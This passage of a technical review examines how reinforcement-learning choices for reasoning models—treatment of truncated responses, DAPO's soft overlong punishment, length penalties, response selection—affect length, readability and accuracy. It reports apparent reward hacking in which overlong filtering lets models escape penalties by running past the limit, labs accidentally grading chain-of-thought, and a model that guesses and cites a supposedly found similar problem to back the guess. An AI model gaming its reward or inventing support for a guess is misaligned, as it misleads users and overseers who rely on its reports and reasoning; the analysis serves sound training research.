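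It is also unclear whether the team tested the readability of the first-stage model or of a later version, trained after the fine-tuning on shortened solutions. On problems that all five models solved, Ring-Zero averaged 6,368 tokens, less than half the average of any other model. The team describes the first-stage reasoning as excessively long, so this length comparison probably used a later version, and the readability test may have too. If it did, the result shows that the whole recipe can produce readable text, but not that zero RL does so on its own. Running the same readability test on the first-stage model would show whether zero RL is enough.

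The team also judged the solutions' quality by testing whether weaker models could learn from them. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 78.4 after fine-tuning on 100,000 of Ring-Zero's solutions, compared with 72.6 after fine-tuning on 800,000 from DeepSeek-R1. Clearer reasoning could explain the difference, but Ring-Zero is also much better at mathematics than R1.

### Starting from readable examples

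Developers can also fine-tune a model on readable solutions before reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did for R1. This changes which responses the model samples, and so which ones reinforcement learning can strengthen. If 40% of a model's responses are unreadable, almost every group of 16 will contain at least one unreadable response. If fine-tuning cuts that share to 1%, only about 15% of groups will contain one.

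Starting from readable examples helps most when readable and unreadable reasoning are equally accurate. If an unreadable response is the only correct one in its group, it gets a large advantage, and training can make its style more common. Because the reward doesn't favor readability, the effect of the examples can fade, as it did in DeepSeek's test of its language reward.

Fine-tuning can pass on unreadable reasoning in the same way. *The unintelligibility is ours* predicts that a new model trained on an older model's reasoning will inherit its odd wording, and suggests that some of o3's vocabulary reached GPT-5 this way. This account of OpenAI's training is speculative, but a developer could reduce the risk by removing unreadable examples before fine-tuning.

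We can't determine how much the starting point matters by comparing released models, because companies have sometimes let the reward depend on the reasoning itself. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this happened by accident in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. In some of OpenAI's recent training runs, the models that graded responses could also see the reasoning, according to Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Readable reasoning from these companies' models is therefore weak evidence about the effect of rewarding only correct answers.

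## What changes when cut-off responses are scored differently?

A response cut off at the token limit usually has no final answer to check. Scoring it as wrong punishes sound reasoning that ran out of room, along with loops that would never have ended. Ignoring it spares the sound reasoning but removes the pressure to finish. Developers mainly use three treatments:

- A flat penalty gives a truncated response the same reward as a wrong answer.
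- Overlong filtering leaves truncated responses out of the loss, so the update doesn't directly make their tokens more or less likely.
- Soft overlong punishment starts lowering the reward shortly before the limit, and lowers it further as the response gets longer.

### What a flat penalty encourages

When cut-off responses receive a flat penalty, models tend to learn to finish within the token limit. In *PAEC* (2026), a study of randomness in training, about a tenth of responses hit the 3,072-token limit at first, and the share fell as training went on.

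A model can earn more reward by finishing more of its responses within the token limit, even if it gets no better at solving problems. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which cut off roughly 40% of responses when training began. Over the first 100 steps, training accuracy rose mainly because fewer responses hit the limit, while accuracy among completed responses dropped sharply.

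They explain this by splitting the expected reward into two parts:

$$J=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[p_{\text{finish}}(x)\cdot r_{\text{finish}}(x)\right]$$

If cut-off responses count as wrong, overall accuracy is the share of responses that finish within the limit multiplied by the accuracy of those that do. If 60% of responses finish and 70% of those are correct, overall accuracy is 42%. If 90% finish and only 60% of those are correct, it is 54%. Accuracy among finished responses can fall without the reasoning getting worse, because attempts at hard questions that used to hit the limit may now finish with wrong answers.

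### DAPO's soft punishment

The *DAPO* team argues that a flat penalty can confuse the model about whether its reasoning was valid. Its soft overlong punishment adds a length term to the reward:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0 & |y|\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}\\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-|y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}<|y|\le L_{\max}\\[4pt] -1 & |y|>L_{\max}\end{cases}$$

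Here |*y*| is the response's length, *L*_max is the limit of 20,480 tokens, and *L*_cache is the size of the penalty zone, 4,096 tokens, so responses of up to 16,384 tokens get no length penalty. Correct answers start from a reward of +1 and wrong ones from −1.

| Response length | Length term | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 tokens | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 17,408 tokens | −0.25 | +0.75 | −1.25 |
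| 18,432 tokens | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 tokens | −1 | 0 | −2 |

A truncated response without an answer scores −2. A correct answer at the end of the zone scores 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong answer. If wrong answers scored 0 instead, the two would score the same. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL*, a guide to the company's training software, uses the same lengths and rescales rewards of 0 and 1 to −1 and +1.

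With the penalty, further reasoning must also improve the chance of a correct answer enough to offset the lost points. A correct answer scores 2 points more than a wrong one, so using 18,432 tokens instead of 16,384 raises the expected score only if it raises the chance of being correct by more than 25 percentage points. Using all 20,480 tokens requires a gain of more than 50 percentage points.

Because GRPO compares responses within a group, a penalty on one response changes the advantages of the others. The table shows a group of four responses under each treatment. In the filtering column, the truncated response still counts towards the group's average.

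| Response | Flat penalty | Filtering | Soft punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 6,000 tokens | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.15 |
| Correct, 18,432 tokens | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.73 |
| Wrong, 6,000 tokens | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.52 |
| Truncated at 20,480 tokens | −1.00 | 0 | −1.36 |

The soft punishment doesn't change the short wrong answer's reward, but it raises that answer's advantage from −1.00 to −0.52 because the truncated response lowers the average reward.

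The effect is stronger when no response is correct. Suppose 15 responses run to the limit and one stops early with a wrong answer. The wrong answer scores −1 and the others −2, so the wrong answer gets an advantage of +3.87, and training strongly reinforces stopping early. With a flat penalty, all 16 would have the same reward and the group would have no effect on training.

DAPO's final recipe avoids this problem through dynamic sampling, which discards questions whose responses are all correct or all wrong and draws new ones. Whether this works depends on what the filter compares. The example in verl's *Recipe* (2025), the DAPO documentation for an open-source training program, filters by accuracy, but the documentation also lists the final reward as an option. If the final reward includes the length term, a group of wrong answers with different lengths would pass the filter.

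### What DAPO's results can show

DAPO started from plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B and added techniques one at a time. The table shows AIME 2024 accuracy after each addition, along with later runs from verl's documentation. Clip-higher lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster.

| Technique added | Accuracy in the paper | Accuracy in later runs |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 30% | – |
| Overlong filtering | 36% | – |
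| Clip-higher | 38% | – |
| Soft overlong punishment | 41% | 44% |
| Token-level loss | 42% | 50% |
| Dynamic sampling | 50% | 52% |

The six-point gain from filtering and the three-point gain from soft punishment each depend on what was already in the recipe. Suppose filtering alone would add 6 points, soft punishment alone 7, and both together 9, because they fix some of the same problems. If filtering were added first, it would add 6 points and soft punishment would then add 3. In the reverse order, soft punishment would add 7 and filtering 2.

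The later runs added the techniques in the same order as the paper, but the gain from each technique was different. The token-level loss added 6 points instead of 1, and dynamic sampling added 2 instead of 8. The later run without either technique also used different hardware and software versions, which may explain part of the difference.

Some of the gains are also small compared with the noise in the test. DAPO averaged 32 attempts at each problem. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a report on an NVIDIA reasoning model, gives the standard deviation of such an average as about 1.2 points on AIME 2024. The difference between two such scores would then have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, not counting variation between training runs. The 6-point gain after filtering is more than three times that, but the 3-point gain after soft punishment is less than twice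 that, so it is less certain.

It is also unclear which runs used filtering. The paper's table puts a plus sign before each technique, which suggests that filtering remained in use as later techniques were added. But according to verl's documentation, most experiments in the paper, including the best one, ran without filtering because its effect overlapped with that of soft punishment. The two people credited with the implementation also co-wrote the DAPO paper, so the documentation is probably reliable on this point. If the team dropped filtering when it introduced soft punishment, the rise from 38% to 41% came from replacing one with the other.

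Running the full recipe several times with each technique removed in turn would give a better estimate. For truncated responses, the most useful comparison would be between versions of the final recipe with only filtering, only soft punishment, both, and neither.

### The loophole in filtering

Filtering out cut-off responses lets a response avoid a penalty by running past the length limit. On a hard question, a response that finishes is probably wrong and gets a negative advantage, while one that is cut off gets an advantage of zero. Training then lowers the probability of wrong answers, which raises the probability of other responses, including ones that never reach an answer.

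He et al. compared a flat penalty for truncated responses with two kinds of filtering, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. The first kind removed truncated responses before computing the group's average reward. The second included them in the average but set their advantages to zero.

The difference matters in a group of 16 responses where one is correct, seven are wrong and eight are truncated. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

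| Treatment | Correct answer | Each wrong answer | Each truncated response | Sum over finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat penalty | +3.87 | −0.26 | −0.26 | +2.07 |
| Filtering after the average | +3.87 | −0.26 | 0 | +2.07 |
| Filtering before the average | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0 | 0 |

Truncated responses lower the average reward when they are included in it, so the advantages of the finished responses add up to a positive number and training still favours finishing. If the program removes truncated responses before calculating the average, the advantages of the finished responses always add up to zero, and training no longer favours finishing.

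When truncated responses were filtered out before the average was computed, accuracy among finished responses kept rising, but the share of truncated responses climbed steadily and overall training accuracy fell. He and colleagues call this apparent reward hacking. The label fits if accuracy among finished responses is treated as the training reward, because the method improves that accuracy. Filtering after the average was computed gave results between those of the other two treatments.

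This is good evidence that filtering can make truncation more common. It doesn't show that the model runs over the limit mainly on questions it would get wrong, because the published curves combine all questions. Plotting the truncation share separately for easy and hard questions would test this. If the loophole explains the rise, truncation should increase most on questions where finished answers are usually wrong.

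Filtering also brought no lasting benefit in this test. When allowed about 32,000 tokens, all three models had the same accuracy on AIME 2024, and the one trained with the flat penalty used fewer tokens. In the researchers' main run, training with the flat penalty at the lower limit cut average length from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, with similar accuracy. Both length and accuracy rose once they raised the limit, so training at the lower limit had not stopped the model from learning to reason at length.

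*SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains models to do research with tools, also counts truncated attempts in the group average but leaves them out of the loss. By the arithmetic above, this keeps some of the pressure on the model to finish.

### When filtering helps

Other teams did find a benefit, mostly when the limit was low. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* compares training with and without filtering at four limits. At 8,000 tokens, about 30% of responses exceeded the limit at the start of training, and filtering clearly helped. The benefit was smaller at 16,000 tokens and almost gone at 24,000. At 32,000 tokens, the model trained without filtering did better, by 1.2 points on each of two AIME tests and by 1.5 and 2.9 points on two versions of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench.

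The model trained without filtering at 32,000 tokens also wrote more concisely. It was still slightly ahead when given 64,000 tokens, although the extra room might have helped the model trained with filtering more. This is evidence against the idea that filtering prepares a model to use longer limits later. However, the AIME differences are close to the noise, and both versions had already gone through three earlier stages with filtering.

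*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found a similar pattern with Qwen3-8B and its base model. Filtering helped considerably with a limit of 8,000 tokens but little with 20,000. The responses cut off at 20,000 tokens were mostly repetitive text that would not have ended, so filtering them mostly removes a warranted penalty for repetition. At 8,000, more of the cut-off responses were useful reasoning that needed more tokens to finish, which filtering protects from the penalty.

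The same study reports that filtering reduced the share of truncated responses that were repetitive and could not stop. This share can fall even if the number of loops doesn't. For example, if 60 of 100 truncated responses are loops and filtering lets another 100 sound responses grow past the limit, the share falls from 60% to 30%. The number of loops per 1,000 responses, truncated or not, would be a better measure.

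This explanation doesn't resolve the conflicting results at low limits. He et al. saw no benefit at 8,000 tokens, while the other two teams did. Differences in the models, the data and how each team computed the group average could all contribute. The results may also depend on whether a model is judged after one stage of training or several.

### Filtering only some responses

A developer can also filter only some truncated responses. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on programming problems. They filtered a truncated response only if it was correct or incomplete, did not appear repetitive, and was selected in a random draw.

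Filtering more responses made length grow faster and settle closer to the limit. Filtering 30% of the eligible responses sped up growth about as much as filtering every truncated response. Complete filtering raised accuracy quickly, but accuracy then fell. With selective filtering, accuracy was steadier and ended higher than with complete filtering or none. Selective filtering also reduced the variety of responses less than complete filtering did.

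The repetition check compares the last 128 tokens with the 128 before them. If it requires an exact match, it catches a loop only when 128 is a multiple of the repeated passage's length. It would catch a 16-token sentence repeated word for word, and the response would keep its penalty. It would miss a repeated 20-token sentence because the two blocks would start at different points in the sentence.

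Filtering can also discard too much of the training data. Verma describes a run in which many useful responses hit the token limit. Filtering them out removed most of the batch, and the remaining responses in each group often had the same reward. The model stopped improving, and the recorded loss didn't show why. Raising the limit fixed the problem.

If that takes too much compute, a developer can give credit for answers the model completed before the cut. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) has a model answer several questions in one response. In one example, four truncated responses contain zero, one, two and one correct answers, with an average score of 1/3. The response with two correct answers scores above average and the one with none scores below, so the group still provides a training signal. Discarding every truncated response would lose that signal. The study recommends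 tracking how many groups contain different rewards, since neither average reward nor truncation share measures this directly.

Partial credit works there because each question has its own answer to check. A single long proof usually has no such intermediate answers.

### Context anxiety

A token limit may also change how a response ends. Tang and colleagues report that Ring-Zero sometimes stopped reasoning and guessed as it approached what it treated as the limit. They call this "context anxiety".

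In their example, the model has to count the triangles in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal drawn across it. It starts counting, then cites the time already spent and the ambiguity of the question, and settles for "an educated guess" of 20. It then supports the guess by mentioning a similar problem that it supposedly found.

The model stopped trying to solve this question, although the solution is short. Each triangle has one side on the diagonal, one on a horizontal line and one on a vertical line. Each of the 11 horizontal lines forms a triangle with 10 of the 11 vertical lines. The remaining vertical line crosses it on the diagonal, so all three lines meet at one point. The correct answer is therefore 11 × 10 = 110.

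Under Ring-Zero's reward for format and correctness, a truncated response earned nothing, a properly formatted wrong guess earned one point and a correct answer earned two. This reward can produce the behaviour that Tang and colleagues describe as panic and a conscious choice, even if the model neither panics nor chooses consciously.

Suppose a guess has a 5% chance of being correct. Its expected reward is 1.05, including 1 point for the correct format. If the model continues, it will either reach a correct answer and earn 2 points or hit the length limit and earn 0. Continuing is better only if it has more than a 52.5% chance of success. If the reward measured correctness alone, the threshold would be 5%. The format point therefore makes guessing much more attractive. Tang and colleagues similarly explain that a response without the right format earns nothing, while a guess has some chance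 of success.

Training could quickly strengthen the habit of guessing. If 15 responses in a group hit the limit and one ends with a wrong guess in the right format, the guess gets an advantage of +3.87. Filtering out the truncated responses before averaging would leave the guess as the only response in the group, so it would get no such boost. But filtering would reduce the pressure to finish within the limit.

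There is only weak evidence that Ring-Zero learned where its limit was. Tang and colleagues don't report how many tokens came before the guess in their example, or how often such guesses occur. Another response from the same model includes the phrase "I'll wing it and go with 2". Like the model's other slang, such guesses could come from informal writing in the pretraining data.

The response length limit doubled several times during Ring-Zero's training, which could help test why the model guesses. If it had learned to guess near the limit, its guesses should come later in the response after each increase. If it was imitating people who give up, the position of its guesses should depend more on the question.

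There is better evidence that a model can learn different token limits when the prompt indicates which one applies. In a later stage, Tang and colleagues divided the training questions into three difficulty levels, each with its own instruction and limit, and then tested the model with each instruction.

| Instruction | Training limit | Average length in tests | AIME 2026 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
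| Low | 4,000 tokens | 2,353 tokens | 68.8% |
| Medium | 16,000 tokens | 8,085 tokens | 90.8% |
| High | 64,000 tokens | 20,817 tokens | 91.4% |

The model adjusted its length to the instruction, and its average length stayed well below each limit. The limits may not be the only reason, because the low instruction also came with easier training questions. Tests of the high setting allowed 128,000 tokens, so cutting responses off at the training limit does not alone explain the average length there.

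A limit can also coincide with longer attempts. *SWE-Master* (2026) trained a model to fix software in up to 150 turns, each a single exchange with its tools. After reinforcement learning, its attempts most often lasted 120 to 140 turns, while the earlier version tended to submit sooner. The share of problems solved rose from 57.8% to 61.4%. The model may have used the extra turns for useful debugging, or it may have learned to use most of the turns allowed. Retraining it with a limit of 100 turns would help separate these explanations. If the most common length fell to just below 100 turns, even on problems the model used to solve sooner, the limit would be influencing how long it worked.

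## What do length penalties do, and what do they cost?

A length penalty lowers the reward of longer responses at every length, unlike soft overlong punishment, which starts only near the token limit. It can remove a lot of unnecessary reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote more than a page of reasoning in response to "How much is 1+1?". After Arora and Zanette (2025) trained the same model with a length penalty in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, it answered within a few tokens.

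A length penalty may also discourage long reasoning on problems that need it. How much accuracy the model loses depends largely on which responses the penalty covers and how the training code uses the penalty to compute advantages.

### Three formulas

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a length penalty to train Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from early 2025. It compares each response with the shortest and longest responses to the same question:

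$$\lambda=\frac{1}{2}-\frac{L-L_{\min}}{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}$$

*Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) describes a length term, λ, that is positive for answers shorter than the middle of the length range and negative for longer ones. A correct answer has λ, multiplied by a weight, added to its reward. A wrong answer gets λ only when λ is negative, so a long wrong answer loses reward but a short one gains nothing.

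Arora and Zanette penalize only correct answers:

$$R=\begin{cases}1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\dfrac{L-\mu}{s}\right) & \text{if correct}\\[4pt] 0 & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}$$

Here μ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct responses to that question. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.1, a correct answer of average length scores 0.95, and an extremely long one still scores at least 0.9. Because α is below 1, a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one.

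Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, make the penalty depend on difficulty. A correct answer scores 1 plus a length term:

$$R_{\text{length}}=-\alpha\left(1-e^{-\alpha\delta}\right)\frac{L-\mu}{s}$$

The number of correct responses in the group, δ, measures how easy the question is. With the paper's settings (α of 0.2 and groups of eight responses), the multiplier on length rises from 0.07 when two responses are correct to 0.16 when all eight are. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length, and a response that exceeds the token limit scores −1.

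A bonus for short wrong answers would reward the model for giving up early, and none of these formulas gives one. But penalizing long wrong answers can have a similar effect when every answer in a group is wrong. For example, if four wrong answers have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, Kimi's length terms are 0, 0, −0.17 and −0.5. GRPO would turn these into advantages of +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63, so training would favour shorter attempts at a question the model failed on every attempt in the group. The effect should be weaker with Kimi's own training algorithm, which does not divide by the standard deviation. Arora and Zanette's formula gives all four answers a score of 0, so the group has no effect.

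### A group in which every answer is correct

GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes a different problem on easy questions. Suppose a group has four correct answers of 1,000, 1,010, 1,020 and 1,030 tokens, and the length penalty subtracts 0.0001 points per token.

| Length | Reward | Advantage with the division | Advantage without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.900 | +1.34 | +0.0015 |
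| 1,010 tokens | 0.899 | +0.45 | +0.0005 |
| 1,020 tokens | 0.898 | −0.45 | −0.0005 |
| 1,030 tokens | 0.897 | −1.34 | −0.0015 |

Making the penalty ten times smaller would shrink both the reward differences and the standard deviation tenfold, so the advantages computed with the division would stay the same. (Training code usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation, so a very small penalty does have less effect.) The 1,030-token answer is correct and only 3% longer than the shortest, yet training discourages it about as strongly as it would a mistake.

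If the longest answer were wrong instead, the three correct ones would each get about +0.58, and their lengths would hardly matter. A small penalty therefore has little influence while most groups contain both right and wrong answers. As the model improves from answering a question correctly 70% of the time to 99%, the share of groups of 16 that are entirely correct rises from 0.3% to 85%. These groups have no effect on training without a length penalty, but with one they all push the model towards shorter text at full strength. A setting that looked harmless early in training can therefore shorten responses quickly later on.

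In principle, this process limits itself, because once responses become too short to be reliable, wrong answers reappear in the groups and correctness dominates again. In practice, responses may shorten too fast. Arora and Zanette show that if rewards in an all-correct group are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, dividing by the standard deviation gives the shortest answer an advantage of √3 (about 1.73), whatever the value of α. When they trained with this division, length fell rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply. Their main method subtracts the average reward of the other responses without dividing. With α at 0.1, the 1,000-token answer above would then get an advantage of about +0.04.

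This makes α matter again, but small differences in length still count as much as large ones. Arora and Zanette's reward already divides length by its standard deviation, so answers of 1,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 10,000 tokens would get the same four rewards as the group above. Kimi's formula has the same property. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) objects to standardized penalties for this reason and proposes a reward based on actual length:

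$$1+\frac{\alpha}{L^{\gamma}}$$

Under this formula, cutting 500 tokens from a short answer raises the reward more than cutting 500 from a long one. But if every answer in a group is correct, GRPO's division would remove the effect of α here too.

Tan and colleagues keep the division and adjust the advantages afterwards. If a correct answer's advantage is below the smallest positive advantage in its group, they raise it to that value. They cap wrong answers' advantages at zero. In the example, the advantages of the two longer answers would both rise to +0.45. All four answers would then become more likely, and the shortest would gain most.

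The adjustment also matters in groups that mix correct and incorrect answers. Suppose seven of eight answers are correct, and the longest correct one is 1.5 standard deviations above the average length. Under Arora and Zanette's formula with α at 0.4, that answer scores about 0.67 while the group averages 0.70, so training makes it less likely even though it is correct. With α at 0.1, it scores 0.92 and the group averages 0.83, so training makes it more likely.

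### When to switch the penalty on

Moonshot AI found in early experiments that a length penalty could slow the first phase of training, so it trained Kimi k1.5 without the penalty at first and then applied a constant one.

An experiment in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) supports this order. The researchers applied reinforcement learning to two versions of a model, saved after 5,000 and 50,000 pretraining steps. Without a length penalty, both learned the task, but the earlier version's responses were almost all long. With the same penalty, the later version became accurate and brief, but training failed on the earlier one. The researchers explain that the earlier version had not yet learned to produce correct medium-length responses for the penalty to favor.

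*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) argues that a constant penalty always costs some accuracy. It writes the objective as accuracy minus a cost per token:

$$J(L)=\text{Acc}(L)-\lambda L$$

With a penalty of λ per token, the best length is where one more token adds exactly λ to accuracy. Where accuracy levels off, one more token adds nothing, so any positive λ makes the best length shorter than that. The paper proposes rewarding length early in training and penalizing it later. That might help the model learn more before compression starts, but any penalty still in force at the end would still make the best length shorter than the length where accuracy levels off.

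Arora and Zanette prove that the best possible model under their reward is still 100% accurate. But they assume that the model can learn to answer every question correctly with certainty, so it only has to choose the shortest correct response. If longer reasoning raises the chance of success, their reward also trades accuracy against length. Suppose an attempt of average length succeeds 80% of the time. With α at 0.4, an attempt 1.5 standard deviations longer has to succeed at least 95% of the time to earn as much reward on average. With α at 0.1, 83% is enough.

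### Tokens saved and accuracy lost

Arora and Zanette trained two distilled models for 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems. With α at 0.1, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses on MATH-500 fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by one percentage point. With α at 0.2, its responses on AIME 2024 fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by two points. The strongest penalty, with α at 0.4, shortened responses quickly but reduced accuracy more than the others.

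Responses also became shorter in a run with α at 0, so the penalty caused only part of the reduction. Compared with that run, an α of 0.2 reduced token use by 77% on the easy GSM8K problems but only 22% on AIME, apparently because the model had learned to cut more where long responses were less necessary.

Tan and colleagues tested a length penalty alongside a more targeted method, which uses a second model fine-tuned to find the sentence where the correct answer first appears. Reasoning after that sentence gets a smaller advantage, down to half the normal value if it contains many rechecks or changes of approach. The table shows averages over four mathematics benchmarks for the same 7-billion-parameter model.

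| Training | Accuracy | Tokens | Redundant steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 7,591 | – |
| GRPO | 71.3% | 7,263 | – |
| Length penalty only | 68.9% | 4,944 | 4.8 |
| Less weight after the answer only | 70.3% | 5,174 | 3.4 |
| Both | 71.1% | 4,656 | 3.5 |

The length penalty alone cut token use by 32% compared with GRPO but lowered the score by 2.4 points. Reducing the weight of later text saved nearly as many tokens, lowered the score by only one point and left fewer redundant steps. Combining the two methods scored almost as well as GRPO on average, but 2.3 and 2.8 points lower on the two AIME sets. The tests also stopped every response at about 16,000 tokens, which favours models that write less.

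### Where accuracy peaks

Shorter reasoning sometimes improves accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compares many training runs that differ mainly in how strongly they discourage length, using three small models, four mathematics benchmarks and two programming benchmarks. One of the penalties it tests is Arora and Zanette's. In many of these comparisons, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell.

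The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024. It scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response under the best penalty, compared with 19.5% and over 12,000 tokens without a penalty. Qwen3-1.7B did as well or slightly better without a penalty.

The researchers sampled several responses to each problem and found that the most common answer was correct more often as reasoning got longer, even where average accuracy had stopped rising. In a hypothetical example, a model with medium-length reasoning attempts two problems ten times each. It gets the first right nine times. It gets the second right four times and gives the same wrong answer five times. Its average accuracy is 65%, and its most common answer is correct only on the first problem. A model with longer reasoning gets the first problem right seven times and the second five times, and its wrong answers are all different. Its average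 accuracy is 60%, but its most common answer is correct on both problems.

The best length therefore depends on how people use the model. A user who asks once is better off near the peak, while a system that samples many answers and takes a vote may benefit from longer reasoning. Each point comes from a separately trained model, so something other than the extra text may have made the answers vary more.

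### Selecting responses instead of penalizing them

*QLPO* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) shortens responses without changing the reward. The method samples 16 responses to each question and trains on eight. It keeps the proportion of right and wrong answers about the same but is more likely to select short right answers and long wrong ones. If eight of the 16 are right, for example, it might keep four right answers, three of them short, and four wrong answers, three of them long. The answers that training reinforces are then more often short.

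Every correct answer still scores the same, so a long one cannot get a negative advantage for its length. When all 16 answers are correct, their advantages are zero and the group has no effect. QLPO should therefore push less for short answers on questions the model has mastered, whereas a length penalty combined with GRPO's division dominates most on those questions.

| Model and benchmark | GRPO accuracy | GRPO tokens | QLPO accuracy | QLPO tokens |
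|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 92.1% | 4,119 | 92.2% | 2,780 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 57.1% | 12,237 | 57.9% | 9,223 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, OlympiadBench | 50.7% | 17,138 | 50.0% | 6,621 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIME 2024 | 83.3% | 13,355 | 82.1% | 9,692 |

The paper's abstract reports a 30% to 70% reduction in length. In its main results, the reduction compared with GRPO ranges from 12% to 68%, and it is below 30% in 13 of the 25 comparisons. Accuracy mostly stayed within about a point or two, but training has to generate twice as many responses.

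GFPO, an earlier method, keeps the shortest responses whether they are right or wrong, and in the QLPO experiments it made responses longer. The QLPO researchers explain that if most of the text in the short responses belongs to wrong answers, training pushes the model away from short responses altogether. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* also failed to reproduce GFPO's reductions in length.

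### When the reasoning disappears

Too much pressure towards brevity can eliminate reasoning. In preliminary tests for *Think Right* (2025), simply favouring shorter responses drastically reduced both length and accuracy. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that suggests search queries, describes a temporary stage in which a fixed penalty produced direct predictions with little visible reasoning. With continued training, the reasoning phase disappeared faster than the model learned to base its suggestions on the user's data. The report points out that a short response may mean that the user's intent was obvious, or that the model guessed a popular query without using the input, and a length penalty treats both the same.

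Reasoning can also shrink without a length penalty. Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, trained models on yes-or-no judgements for Netflix, such as whether a user's query is sensitive. After about 70 steps of GRPO with a reward only for the right label, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses became much shorter. The researchers describe a collapse towards zero, but their results show a fall from about 300 tokens to 170.

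They then tried three ways to keep the reasoning long, aiming for about 1,000 tokens. The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the "yes" and "no" cases.

| Reward | Score | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.805 | 300 tokens |
| Correctness only | 0.749 | 170 tokens |
| Bonus for every token | 0.210 | 8,192 tokens |
| Penalty for falling short of the target | 0.760 | 990 tokens |
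| Bonus for length below the target, only if correct | 0.851 | 980 tokens |

The per-token bonus led the model to write repetitive nonsense up to the length limit. The penalty for short responses led it to write coherent filler and then guess. Only the bonus tied to correct answers improved on the original model.

Dong and colleagues suggest that the model shortened its reasoning because guessing directly earned as much reward. The scores fit this, since the original model scored 0.748 when told to answer without reasoning, almost the same as after GRPO. GRPO's division by response length, which favours short correct answers, may have contributed. But it probably doesn't fully explain the lower score, because Dr. GRPO, which drops that division, reached only 0.758.

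Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on multiple-choice questions about audio recordings. With plain GRPO and no length penalty, the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing. They then had another model grade the reasoning against a list of criteria, and responses grew without limit because longer reasoning can meet more criteria. With a length penalty added to the grading, length stabilized.

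In that combination, the penalty balances a reward for useful detail. The grading may also protect against the all-correct problem. The team keeps only criteria that some responses in a group meet and others fail, so even when every answer is correct, the rewards usually differ for reasons besides length.

### Ring-Zero's shortened solutions

Tang and colleagues argue that penalties often fail to curb length reliably. They instead shortened Ring-Zero's reasoning between stages of reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the base model on trimmed versions of the shortest correct solutions. They introduced the low, medium and high token limits in the final stage.

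The table adds results from HMMT, a university-run competition for high-school students, and IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. The main results give average lengths only for the final stage.

| Stage | AIME 2026 | HMMT, November 2025 | IMOAnswerBench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reinforcement learning | 84.2% | 75.8% | 59.3% | – |
| Fine-tuning on shortened solutions | 88.1% | 79.9% | 63.8% | – |
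| More reinforcement learning | 92.5% | 87.1% | 72.7% | – |
| Same model, extended context | 93.2% | 90.8% | 75.5% | – |
| Final stage, low | 68.8% | 65.3% | 54.1% | 2,353 tokens |
| Final stage, medium | 90.8% | 84.8% | 70.8% | 8,085 tokens |
| Final stage, high | 91.4% | 86.4% | 72.7% | 20,817 tokens |

The final stage lowered scores on all seven benchmarks, by 0.9 to 4.4 points, when the earlier model and the final model's high setting were both tested with an extended context, which lets a model handle longer text. Tang and colleagues call the loss slight, and on AIME 2026 the score fell only from 92.5% to 91.4%, but that comparison is less fair because only the final model had the extended context. They attribute the loss to a shortage of very long training examples and interference from the two shorter settings.

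Shortening before fine-tuning does not always work this well. Arora and Zanette also fine-tuned their models on the shortest correct response out of eight, but this worked less well than cutting off the original model's responses at a token limit. They used only about 2,200 to 2,500 examples, didn't trim them and started from models that already reasoned at length. Tang and colleagues did not test a length penalty on Ring-Zero, so their results don't show that their method works better than a length penalty.

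### Do penalties cure loops and unreadable text?

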